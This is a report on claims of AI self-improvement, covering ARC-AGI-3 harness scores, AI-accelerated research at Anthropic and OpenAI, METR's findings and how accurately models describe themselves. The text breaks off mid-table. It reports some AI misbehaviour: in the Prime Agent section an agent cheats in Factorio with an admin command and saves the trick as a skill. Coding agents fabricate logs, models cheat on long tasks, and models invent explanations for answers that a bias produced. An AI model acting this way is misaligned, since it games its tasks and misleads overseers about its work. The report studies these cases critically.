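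ARC Prize classes Poetiq's software as a refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it against the puzzle's examples and uses the result to try again. Using the software raised the cost per task about 38-fold, to $31. ARC Prize's results include no run of plain Gemini 3 Pro with the same budget for repeated attempts and the same kind of checking, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from Poetiq's design.

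Poetiq has released code that reproduces its submissions. According to the instructions, a user supplies access keys for the models, edits a file to choose a configuration, and runs the solver. When the solver revises a draft, it makes what Chen and colleagues call a task-local correction, which improves the answer to one puzzle but does not change the solver itself before the next puzzle.

Any recursive self-improvement must have happened in the process that produced the solver. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) describes a "meta-system" that Poetiq wants to extend from puzzles to long tasks. An analysis on the community site Skool, *poetiq*, says the released code leaves out this proprietary part. Skool posts are weak evidence, but the release instructions are consistent with this. ARC Prize verified the solver's performance, not how Poetiq produced it. Outsiders can't rerun the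 meta-system because they don't have it, so for now the claim that it improves itself rests on the company's word.

### The dispute over Prime Agent

In August 2026, the company Prime Intellect released an open-source harness and called it self-improving. Prime Intellect's *Prime Agent* describes how a model works in a continuous Python session, where it can run code and start other agents for parts of a task. The model can also save notes, facts, reusable skills and descriptions of useful helper agents. A function called "refine" reads the record of recent work and makes a small edit to this saved material. The edit doesn't change the model's weights or basic instructions, and a user can undo it if it is bad.

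Prime Intellect reported 95.5% on version 3 with Claude Opus 5, just above a human expert score of 95.4%. That was the best of three runs, and the other two scored 95.0% and 95.2%, so the harness's average was slightly below the human score. Agentpedia, a guide to AI tools, points out that the scorecard Prime Intellect linked to belongs to the middle run.

The score also comes from the 25 public games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% for the same model, but on hidden games and in the official harness. The abstract of the technical paper *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless presents the result as a rise from 30% to 95.5%. Later in the paper, the researchers explain that they also ran Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness, and that it scored below the published result. They used the published score instead, and acknowledge that such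 figures "situate the result rather than isolate a causal harness effect".

Peter Wang, a co-founder of Shortcut AI, read the code the day after the release. 机器之心's *开源Agent框架刷爆ARC-AGI-3，「自我改进」的RLM harness引争议* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news outlet, describes his two objections. He objected that Prime Intellect advertised a "recursive language model" but had set the maximum recursion depth to 1, so the main agent could start helpers but the helpers could not start their own. Wang saw little difference between this and many existing harnesses. He also objected that developers can study the public games, and other people's solutions to them, and adjust a harness until it does well.

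The August 24 version of the technical paper bears on both of Wang's points, though it isn't presented as a reply. Karten and colleagues describe a week-long run of the factory-building game Factorio in which the main agent started 633 helpers one level down. They call the result a shallow tree that reflects parallel work "rather than deeper recursion", and so more or less accept Wang's description. Prime Intellect had said at the release that it built the harness for general coding and changed only the task prompt for ARC-AGI-3. That makes heavy tuning to the public games less likely. A score on hidden games would be better evidence, but the paper doesn't give one.

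Wang is right about the depth setting, but it has little to do with recursive self-improvement. A "recursive" language model in this sense calls another model to handle part of a task, and could do so ten levels deep without making any lasting change to itself. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won ARC Prize's top paper award in 2025, is recursive in a different sense. It is a small network that revises its draft answer up to 16 times. Prime Agent's refine function is the part that could make lasting improvements, and neither of Wang's objections concerns it.

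Karten and colleagues don't report running the harness on the same ARC-AGI-3 games with the refining function switched off, which would be needed to show whether refining helped. A system evidently doesn't need the function to score this high. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a higher score for Opus 5 in what its makers call a minimal harness, and NVIDIA reports 100% with the same model in its own agent system. All of these are developers' own figures.

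*Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) had earlier tested only the component of Prime Agent that lets an agent edit its saved material. The component scored 20.54% at a total cost of $774, when the best verified model had 1.5%. ARC Prize's community leaderboard lists this result, too, under the public games, so it is not directly comparable with the verified score. The later rise to 95.5% came with both a newer model and a larger harness, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

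Saved notes are a further problem on public games because they can carry solutions from one attempt to the next. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent using GPT-5.6 that completed every public game. Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42% using manuals the first agent had written. Learning from written advice is useful, but the score does not show how either model would do on a game without a manual. A harness that keeps notes from earlier attempts at the same games could produce an equally large rise in scores.

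The clearest evidence that Prime Agent's refining changes later behavior is a case of reward hacking in Factorio. The agent discovered an administrator command that put materials directly into its machines, and used it despite a recurring message not to cheat. The refine function saved the trick as a skill and built more efficient versions of it. Karten and colleagues recommend giving such agents access only to the commands they need, checking the game state independently, and keeping a way to remove contaminated skills.

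### Higher scores from an unchanged model

A score can also jump without any claim of self-improvement. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on the hidden games of version 3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

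OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from earlier moves, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old material instead of deleting it. With the same weights, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's 38.3% with ARC Prize's 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. But OpenAI's figure is for public games and ARC Prize's is for hidden ones, so the two numbers do not show which model is better.

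With GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize ran the comparison itself, on the semi-private games. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize published these scores:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
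| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The reasoning setting hardly affected Astra's score in the Provider Adapter. With the setting at "none", Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than it did in the Standard harness at the maximum setting. The run that reached 99.9% also cost less than the run that reached 62.7% ($18,817 versus $26,098). The 99.9% is the best of six similar results, and the differences among them are too small to show that "high" is the best setting.

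News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet did this too, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison because both scores come from the Standard harness. The difference between the models is still very large, but the other 37 points of Astra's 99.9% came from the harness.

OpenAI argues that a benchmark never measures a model alone. It trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning and sells them with that feature, so a test that discards the reasoning runs them under conditions they were not trained for. ARC Prize wants a minimal interface that is the same for every company, because otherwise a difference in scores could come from the companies' software. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with such an interface.

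The two positions differ less than they seem to. Responding to OpenAI's results, Chollet said, according to The Decoder, that general settings are fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the benchmark. He objects to harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He acknowledges that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but accepts this if everyone reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

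When testing a claim of self-improvement, using the same harness before and after matters more than which harness the tester prefers. The quality of the starting harness also matters. If a self-editing agent began in a harness that discarded its reasoning, it might gain 25 points by finding one setting to change. The gain would be real and useful, but almost any improver could have made it, just as almost any could have fixed the typing error in the earlier example of two coding agents. It would therefore be weak evidence that the agent could find a second improvement.

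### When people put the solution into the harness

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the strongest models scored below 1% on it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test with Duke University that illustrates ARC Prize's objection to custom harnesses. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders already knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Without the harness, it scored 0% on both.

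ARC Prize concluded that the model could perceive the games well enough, and that the hand-built strategies did not carry over. Two games are too few to show how often this happens. Harnesses have also improved since, and several now complete all 25 public games with newer models, so a harness can help on more than one game. But the Duke result shows that people can raise a score from zero to nearly perfect by writing down what they have learned about a game. If a developer watches a model fail, works out why and edits the harness, the developer has done most of the learning.

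Success on public games can mislead developers too. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one of the three winning entrants in the first stage of this year's contest did not find that local tests on the public games reliably predicted leaderboard scores. That entrant's best run came with all the program's extra machinery switched off.

### Letting models revise their own harness

In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had each model write and revise a harness for ARC-AGI-3 without a human developer. Each model started with a bare set of files and wrote a complete harness. It then went through two rounds of playing five public games through the harness, studying the records and scores, and revising the code. The other 20 public games were held out, and the model saw no results from them.

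The study covered nine combinations of model and reasoning setting, with three independent runs of each. After two revisions, the average score rose by 8.42 points on the five development games but by 2.80 points on the held-out games. The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the true average could be a useful improvement or none. Held-out scores rose by more than 5 points in nine of the 27 runs, fell by more than 5 in three, and changed by 5 or less in the other 15.

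Many of the smaller changes could be noise. When Lehmann and Vahdati ran one finished harness ten times on the same 20 games, its scores had a standard deviation of about 4 points. The difference between two single scores would have a standard deviation of nearly 6, so a 5-point gain in one run is weak evidence of improvement. Repeated tests did confirm two larger changes, a gain of about 31 points and a loss of about 17.

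In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol improved how its harness managed memory and limited its moves, and the held-out score rose from 29.24 to 53.56. In another, Sol used a higher reasoning setting and replaced linked calls with separate ones and a small memory. The cost per game fell from $31.39 to $7.18, but the score also fell, from 43.95 to 21.99. This change made the harness more like the one OpenAI blamed for Sol's low official score.

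The instructions allowed the models to leave a harness unchanged, but all 54 revisions changed at least 84 lines of code. Lehmann and Vahdati later calculated the result if each run had kept whichever of its three versions scored best on the development games. The held-out gain would have been 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68, and nine runs would have kept the original. This suggests that the models were worse at judging their changes than at making them, but Lehmann and Vahdati chose the rule after seeing the held-out results, so it needs a fresh test.

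Better harnesses were possible. With Claude Opus 5, the twice-revised harnesses averaged 39.95 on the held-out games, while Tycho, a harness that Lehmann and others developed with human guidance, scored 100 on every public game with the same model and setting. Tycho's developers had used the full public set to choose among strategies, so the gap may not be due to human guidance alone. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, needed little help and scored between 92.6 and 97.6 with the harnesses it built for itself.

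This is the most careful test so far of self-made improvements on ARC-AGI-3, with reruns, held-out games and a score for every version. But the system making the improvements did not change. The models did all their coding through the same general-purpose tool, OpenCode, and the harness they revised only played games. Even a large gain would have shown only that the models could improve a game-playing program, and would not have shown that they had become better at improving it.

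ARC Prize has no test for that either. In September 2026 it said it was exploring how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, but it did not propose a method.

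## What AI companies report about AI speeding up AI research

An AI company can't repeat its last year the way Lehmann and Vahdati could rerun one finished harness ten times to see how much its score varied by chance. Between one model and the next, the company hires researchers, buys chips and gives its staff better AI tools, and each of these helps make the next model stronger. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, reports in *Our latest work* that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing about fourfold a year. So if a company's models start to improve faster, the AI tools are only one possible cause. Measuring their contribution requires estimating how fast the same people with the same chips would have progressed without them.

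AI companies mostly report things that are easier to measure than the speedup itself, such as how much code AI writes, how well it does on particular research tasks and how much work staff delegate to it.

### Code, experiments and judgment at Anthropic

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase by May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

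Together, the two figures mean that Claude adds over six times as much code as engineers used to merge in total. Most of this can't be replacing code that people would otherwise have written, so its value depends on whether the extra code was worth writing. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In April, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same, but Anthropic lists this as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so it didn't save the company four years.

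Anthropic repeats a more controlled test with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

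Because the task stays the same, this is good evidence that Claude has become much better at optimizing code against a fixed measure. It doesn't mean that Anthropic trains its real models 52 times faster. Code that can be made 52 times faster was very inefficient to begin with, and Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends heavily on the starting code.

Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, perhaps ten times as many hours as the researchers worked, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment themselves,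 but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers, working with Claude, had gone down a wrong path. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher did. It rated the suggestion better in 51% of comparisons for the best model of November 2025 and in 64% for Mythos Preview.

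The researchers had gone wrong in all 129 cases, so they were easy to beat. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time, which suggests that the judge did not simply prefer Claude's ideas. The overall win rate therefore depends heavily on which cases are chosen. If a researcher went wrong in a quarter of decisions and made strong moves in the rest, a model with these two win rates would beat the researcher about 31% of the time.

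### Who leads the work

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. The figure comes from an index that divides the work into 378 kinds of task and rates each on a scale made by Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale as running from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, called "leads", it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. By August, more than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5.

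The website Globaia lists the monthly shares at AL4, which were 1% in March, then 3%, 12%, 14%, 22%, and 26% in August. The rise could be steep partly because a task that improves gradually counts toward the share only once it moves from AL3 to AL4, and many tasks may have done so at around the same time.

Anthropic had Claude make the ratings and checked them against ratings by its staff. Claude and the staff agreed exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time, while two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. Claude's ratings are about as good as anyone could expect on such a vague scale. But an error of one level matters a great deal here, because well over half of the work is rated AL3, just below the level at which Claude "leads". If one in ten AL3 tasks were wrongly rated a level higher, the share that Claude "leads" would rise by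 about seven percentage points.

Even a perfectly accurate rating would show only how work is divided between people and AI. A team could give AI a quarter of its tasks and finish no sooner, for instance if people spent the time they saved checking the results.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

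By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a day. Before June, the ratio was below one. The figure measures running time, so an agent that runs for eight hours and fails counts as much as one that succeeds. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* says the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

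Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI points out that its computing power had grown too. Researchers with more chips can run more experiments whether or not an agent helps them.

OpenAI also examined whether the agents succeeded, using another AI system to classify the results and leaving out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. This fits OpenAI's definition of an intern, which includes human direction, but it means that many of these successes came from a person and an agent working together. Deciding what to work on still made up very little of what the agents wrote.

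Some evidence suggests that the agents do remove obstacles. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with technical problems saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. But OpenAI expects overall progress to rise less than its activity figures.

### From faster coding to faster research

A small example shows why. Suppose a project takes ten days. A researcher spends four of them writing code, three waiting for experiments to run, and three deciding what to try and checking results. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the four days shrink to half a day. The other six stay as they were, so the project takes 6.5 days and the overall speed-up is 10/6.5, or about 1.54. In general,

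$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/k}$$

where $f$ is the share of the time that the faster step used to take and $k$ is how many times faster it has become. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would still need six days, and the speed-up could not exceed 1.67. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because people could not review code as fast as Claude produced it.

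The example assumes that each project needs as much code as before. If so, researchers who finish 1.54 times as many projects would also produce 1.54 times as much code, yet Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much. Kwa (2026), of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues from this mismatch that the true gain is larger. Because code now takes less effort to write, researchers may be using it in place of other work, for example by building a tool that checks results for them.

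One standard way for economists to describe such a trade-off is

$$\text{research output} = C^{0.4} \times W^{0.6}$$

where $C$ is the amount of code, $W$ is the amount of other work, and the exponents match the 40% and 60% of the time in the example. Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work then gives $8^{0.4}$, or about 2.3 times as much research. The same improvement in coding is worth 1.5 or 2.3 depending on whether code can replace other work.

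In all of Kwa's models, coding agents more than double what a researcher at Anthropic produces. But he assumes that each line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and Anthropic's caveat about its line counts gives reason to doubt that. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. One reader replied to Kwa that they can test more product ideas than before but find good ones about as often, which would mean that most of the extra code brings little extra progress.

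### Staff who feel faster

Companies also ask their researchers how much AI helps them. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because of earlier research by METR.

METR ran a randomized trial in 2025 with 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects. Each listed real tasks that needed doing, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but the tasks took them 19% longer with AI.

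The slowdown result is now out of date. It came from a small group of developers using early tools on code they already knew well. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that when METR tried to repeat the study, some developers were no longer willing to work without AI. This undermines the comparison, because the developers who refuse are probably those AI helps most. The way developers work had also changed, which made the time spent on a task harder to measure. METR believes that productivity is improving but no longer trusts this study design to show by how much.

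The gap between perceived and measured speed has held up better than the slowdown, because better tools don't necessarily make people better at judging their own speed. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected to a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its argument about automated research. METR found that the survey had little value as evidence because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and people's poor calibration. By October, Anthropic staff answering informal Slack polls estimated the gain from the newest internal model at about 12 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence too, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the whole company's.

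### Research without a fixed score

Claude did best on tasks with a clear score, such as running time or the share of a gap closed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested something closer to ordinary research. It gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors assessed the results and rejected them in both cases. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, and stronger models have appeared since, but the results are consistent with OpenAI's finding that agents do little of the high-level planning.

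METR's time horizon is a different kind of outside evidence. It measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Anthropic cites it as a sign of accelerating progress because it has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months before. But long tasks give a model more chances to cheat. METR calculated three different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, and did not consider the figures robust. METR also considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have already reached that point.

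### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most direct attempt to measure the pace of progress inside a company came out on 5 November 2026. Tom Cunningham and three colleagues at METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

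The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 points a year since then. The newer rate is 1.9 times the older one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

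METR is confident that computing power for training did not cause the change. Anthropic used more and more of it throughout, but steady growth had already contributed to the earlier rise of 15 points a year. That growth would have had to speed up to explain a faster rise, and METR found that it hadn't.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the rest as of October 2026, with a lot of uncertainty. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, which fits what Anthropic said earlier in the year. According to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic at first credited the upward bend in its scores to advances by human researchers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated that METR's two estimates together imply a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone.

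Anthropic's own estimates have risen over the same months. Its July safety document for Claude Opus 5 states that the model was "not close to substituting" for Anthropic's research staff and had not crossed the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. According to the thezvi blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September document for Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which is not enough to establish a doubling. A later document, for Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the November report as showing that Anthropic had probably crossed its threshold.

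METR itself points out weaknesses in the benchmark trend. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. When METR added other companies' models, the speed-up fell to 1.4. If Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and has since caught up, the lower figure is more accurate. But if the rivals' older models were more closely tuned to these benchmarks, their early scores were too high and 1.4 is too low.

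Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts by arguing that the details could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Its report is much better evidence than a company's own announcement, but the public still has to trust METR's reading of data that nobody else can see.

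### A single jump or a feedback loop

Anthropic makes the best case that faster AI research will become the loop Good described, though it has not yet. In its view, AI research consists mostly of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is already good at that. New ideas on the level of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Anthropic therefore expects "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learns to choose good research questions, because each researcher will direct far more work.

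Amdahl's law counts against the last step. If choosing directions takes 5% of researchers' time now and AI makes everything else instantaneous, research becomes 20 times faster and then stops speeding up. For the acceleration to continue, AI would also have to choose directions itself, or at least speed up that choice. Anthropic's less cautious reading is that this has begun, and the rise from 51% to 64% in its next-step test modestly supports this reading.

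Skeptics doubt that the results show acceleration. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), saw no upward trend in OpenAI's results on real research tasks. thezvi accepts that, based on Anthropic's public models alone, someone could argue for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including the unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration look more likely, so the case for it depends on the scores that outsiders are least able to check.

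Whether a feedback loop sustains itself depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before. Suppose that one improvement to AI speeds up research enough to produce a second improvement $r$ times as large, and so on. If $r$ is less than 1, the total is

$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - r}$$

If $r$ is 0.6, the improvements get smaller and add up to 2.5 times the first one, whereas if $r$ is 1.1, each improvement is larger than the last. Better AI raises $r$, while steps that AI can't speed up and ideas that become harder to find lower it. METR saw no clear limit in algorithms, computing power or data for the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

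A claim of compounding needs repeated swap tests, and none of the companies' figures provides them. A rise from 15 to 29 points a year is compatible with either value of $r$, or with no loop at all. Writers at Scheme, whom Globaia cites, suggest that one larger training run may have produced a single jump, in which case the real speed-up is between 1.2 and 1.5. METR's finding on computing power makes a larger training run a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a single jump of some other kind.

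If the present pace holds, 2027 will bring about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. In the AI Futures Project's model, where each gain speeds up the next, 2027 brings four to five years' worth. Another year of scores would help show which forecast is closer, unless spending on staff and chips also accelerates.

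## Whether models describe their own abilities accurately

The developers in METR's trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. A language model may misjudge itself just as badly, but its self-reports are easier to check than a person's. Researchers can rerun the model from the same point, read the probabilities it assigned to its words, and alter its internal state to see whether its self-report changes.

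The right check depends on what the self-report is about.

| Subject of the self-report | Example | What researchers compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| What the model knows or can do | "I would get this question right" | Its answers when it attempts the task in a separate session |
| How it reached an answer | "I chose B because of the dates" | How its answers shift when researchers change the dates, or something else in the prompt |
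| What it did | "I ran the tests and they passed" | Logs, and the final state of the files or objects |
| Whether it has changed | "I now reason more deeply" | A change that the researchers made themselves, or scores from before and after |

### What a model would answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict their own behavior. For example, they asked a model what the second letter of its answer would be if it had to continue a given list of animals. In a separate session, they had the model continue the list and compared its answer with the prediction. At first, the models' predictions were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

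That rise alone doesn't show that GPT-4o has special knowledge of itself, because another model trained on the same examples might predict GPT-4o's answers equally well. Binder and colleagues therefore trained other models on those examples too.

| Model whose answers were the target | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of an outsider's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
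| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o predicted Llama's answers much less accurately than Llama did, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. GPT-4o's accuracy stopped rising at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more examples did not close the gap. Binder and colleagues conclude that the models have some privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outsider with the same examples lacks. With the older GPT-3.5, the advantage was only 0.8 points.

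Llama also became better at predicting how its answers were distributed, although its training examples showed only its single most likely answer. A model that names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10% should predict an "a" as the second letter with 70% probability. In the animal task, training reduced Llama's average error on such probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 points. A different model with the same training still had an error of 21.3 points.

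Binder and colleagues suspect that the model starts to compute its answer internally and then reads off the answer's second letter. This would explain why the ability to predict its own answers disappears when they are long. The models could not predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write, or even the length of a response. An ARC-AGI puzzle can take pages of reasoning, so these results give little reason to trust a model's forecast that it would solve one.

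There is also a problem with using GPT-4o as the outsider. It differs from Llama in its training data and design, and may simply be bad at imitating Llama. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared models with near-twins instead, such as the same model trained from a different random start. They used 21 open models and gave them no special training. Their measure of what a model really "thinks" about a pair of sentences was the difference

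$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

where $P(S)$ is the probability that the model assigns to a sentence. If $S_1$ is "The keys are lost" and $S_2$ is "The keys is lost", a positive value means that the model is more likely to write the first. Song and colleagues then asked the model outright which sentence was better English.

The models' stated judgments agreed only weakly with their probabilities, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model, so they carried no special information about the model itself. The models had understood the question, because both their judgments and their probabilities usually favored the grammatical sentence.

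These findings are compatible. Binder and colleagues trained their models for self-prediction and Song and colleagues didn't, so the ability may need training to appear. As far as users know, their chatbots normally haven't had such training. A more recent benchmark paper, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), reports that frontier models do have privileged access to their own patterns of behavior without explicit training for it, but that this ability does not carry over easily from one task or model to another. A model that succeeds at one kind of self-report may therefore not succeed at another.

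When a model claims an ability, it is usually claiming that it can get things right. That is harder to predict than the second letter of its own answer, because it depends on the world as well as on the model. Binder and colleagues review several studies in which models learned to forecast whether they would answer a factual question correctly, with some success on new kinds of question. Only one of these studies, by Saurav Kadavath and others in 2022, compared a model's forecasts with an outsider's. The results were mixed but mostly positive for models at about the level of GPT-3.

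### How a model reached its answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and it reads like a record of how they reached the answer. Researchers can test whether that record is accurate by planting a hint. They ask a question once as it stands and once with a remark that a professor favors option C. If the model reliably switches to C when the remark is included, the remark caused the switch, and an accurate explanation should mention it. According to *Latent Introspection* (2026), a 2023 study found that when a bias in the prompt had produced models' answers, the models made up other explanations.

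A detail that a model mentions is therefore better evidence of what it has learned than a detail it omits. Gemini 3 Deep Think's mention of ARC-AGI's colors was good evidence that it had learned the format, but it could have been familiar with the benchmark without mentioning them.

Models might still be able to predict what would make them change an answer. Binder and colleagues tested this with the question "Are you sure?", which leads some models to abandon a correct answer. After training, Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would do so, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, trained on the same examples, predicted Llama's behavior with 76.5% accuracy. Llama's predictions were useful, but GPT-4o's were just as good, so Llama's probably came from visible patterns in the questions.

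In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found the same weakness in experiments that other researchers had taken as evidence of introspection. In one experiment, those researchers had a model read sentences about everyday behavior, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried", and sorted the sentences into two groups according to the model's internal state as it read them. The model then saw some sentences with their group labels and had to label new ones. It did well, which seemed to show that it could read its own internal state.

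But the groups roughly matched whether the sentence described something wrong, which anyone can learn from the sentences alone. Singh and colleagues rebuilt the labels so that they still depended on the internal state but no longer tracked right and wrong. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have reached by always choosing the more common label. A second experiment looked at conflicts between a model's knowledge and false statements in the prompt. Llama 3 70B assigned one set of labels with 46% accuracy, while a simple classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 50%.

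The same applies to ordinary explanations. A chatbot may correctly report that it answered cautiously because the question was about medicine, but a stranger who had read the exchange might give the same explanation. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people, too, often invent plausible reasons for their own behavior without noticing.

### What an agent did

Models' reports of their actions are the easiest to check because actions leave traces. Zhang and colleagues' coding agents fabricated logs, which was detectable because the testing tool had never run. A robot's report can be checked against the position of the objects.

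*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 25 tasks with a simulated two-armed robot, with three attempts at each. An agent ended an attempt by stating whether it had succeeded, and a hidden program checked the physical result without telling the agent. The paper gives a full breakdown for three combinations of model and harness.

| | GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5, reference harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
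|---|---|---|---|
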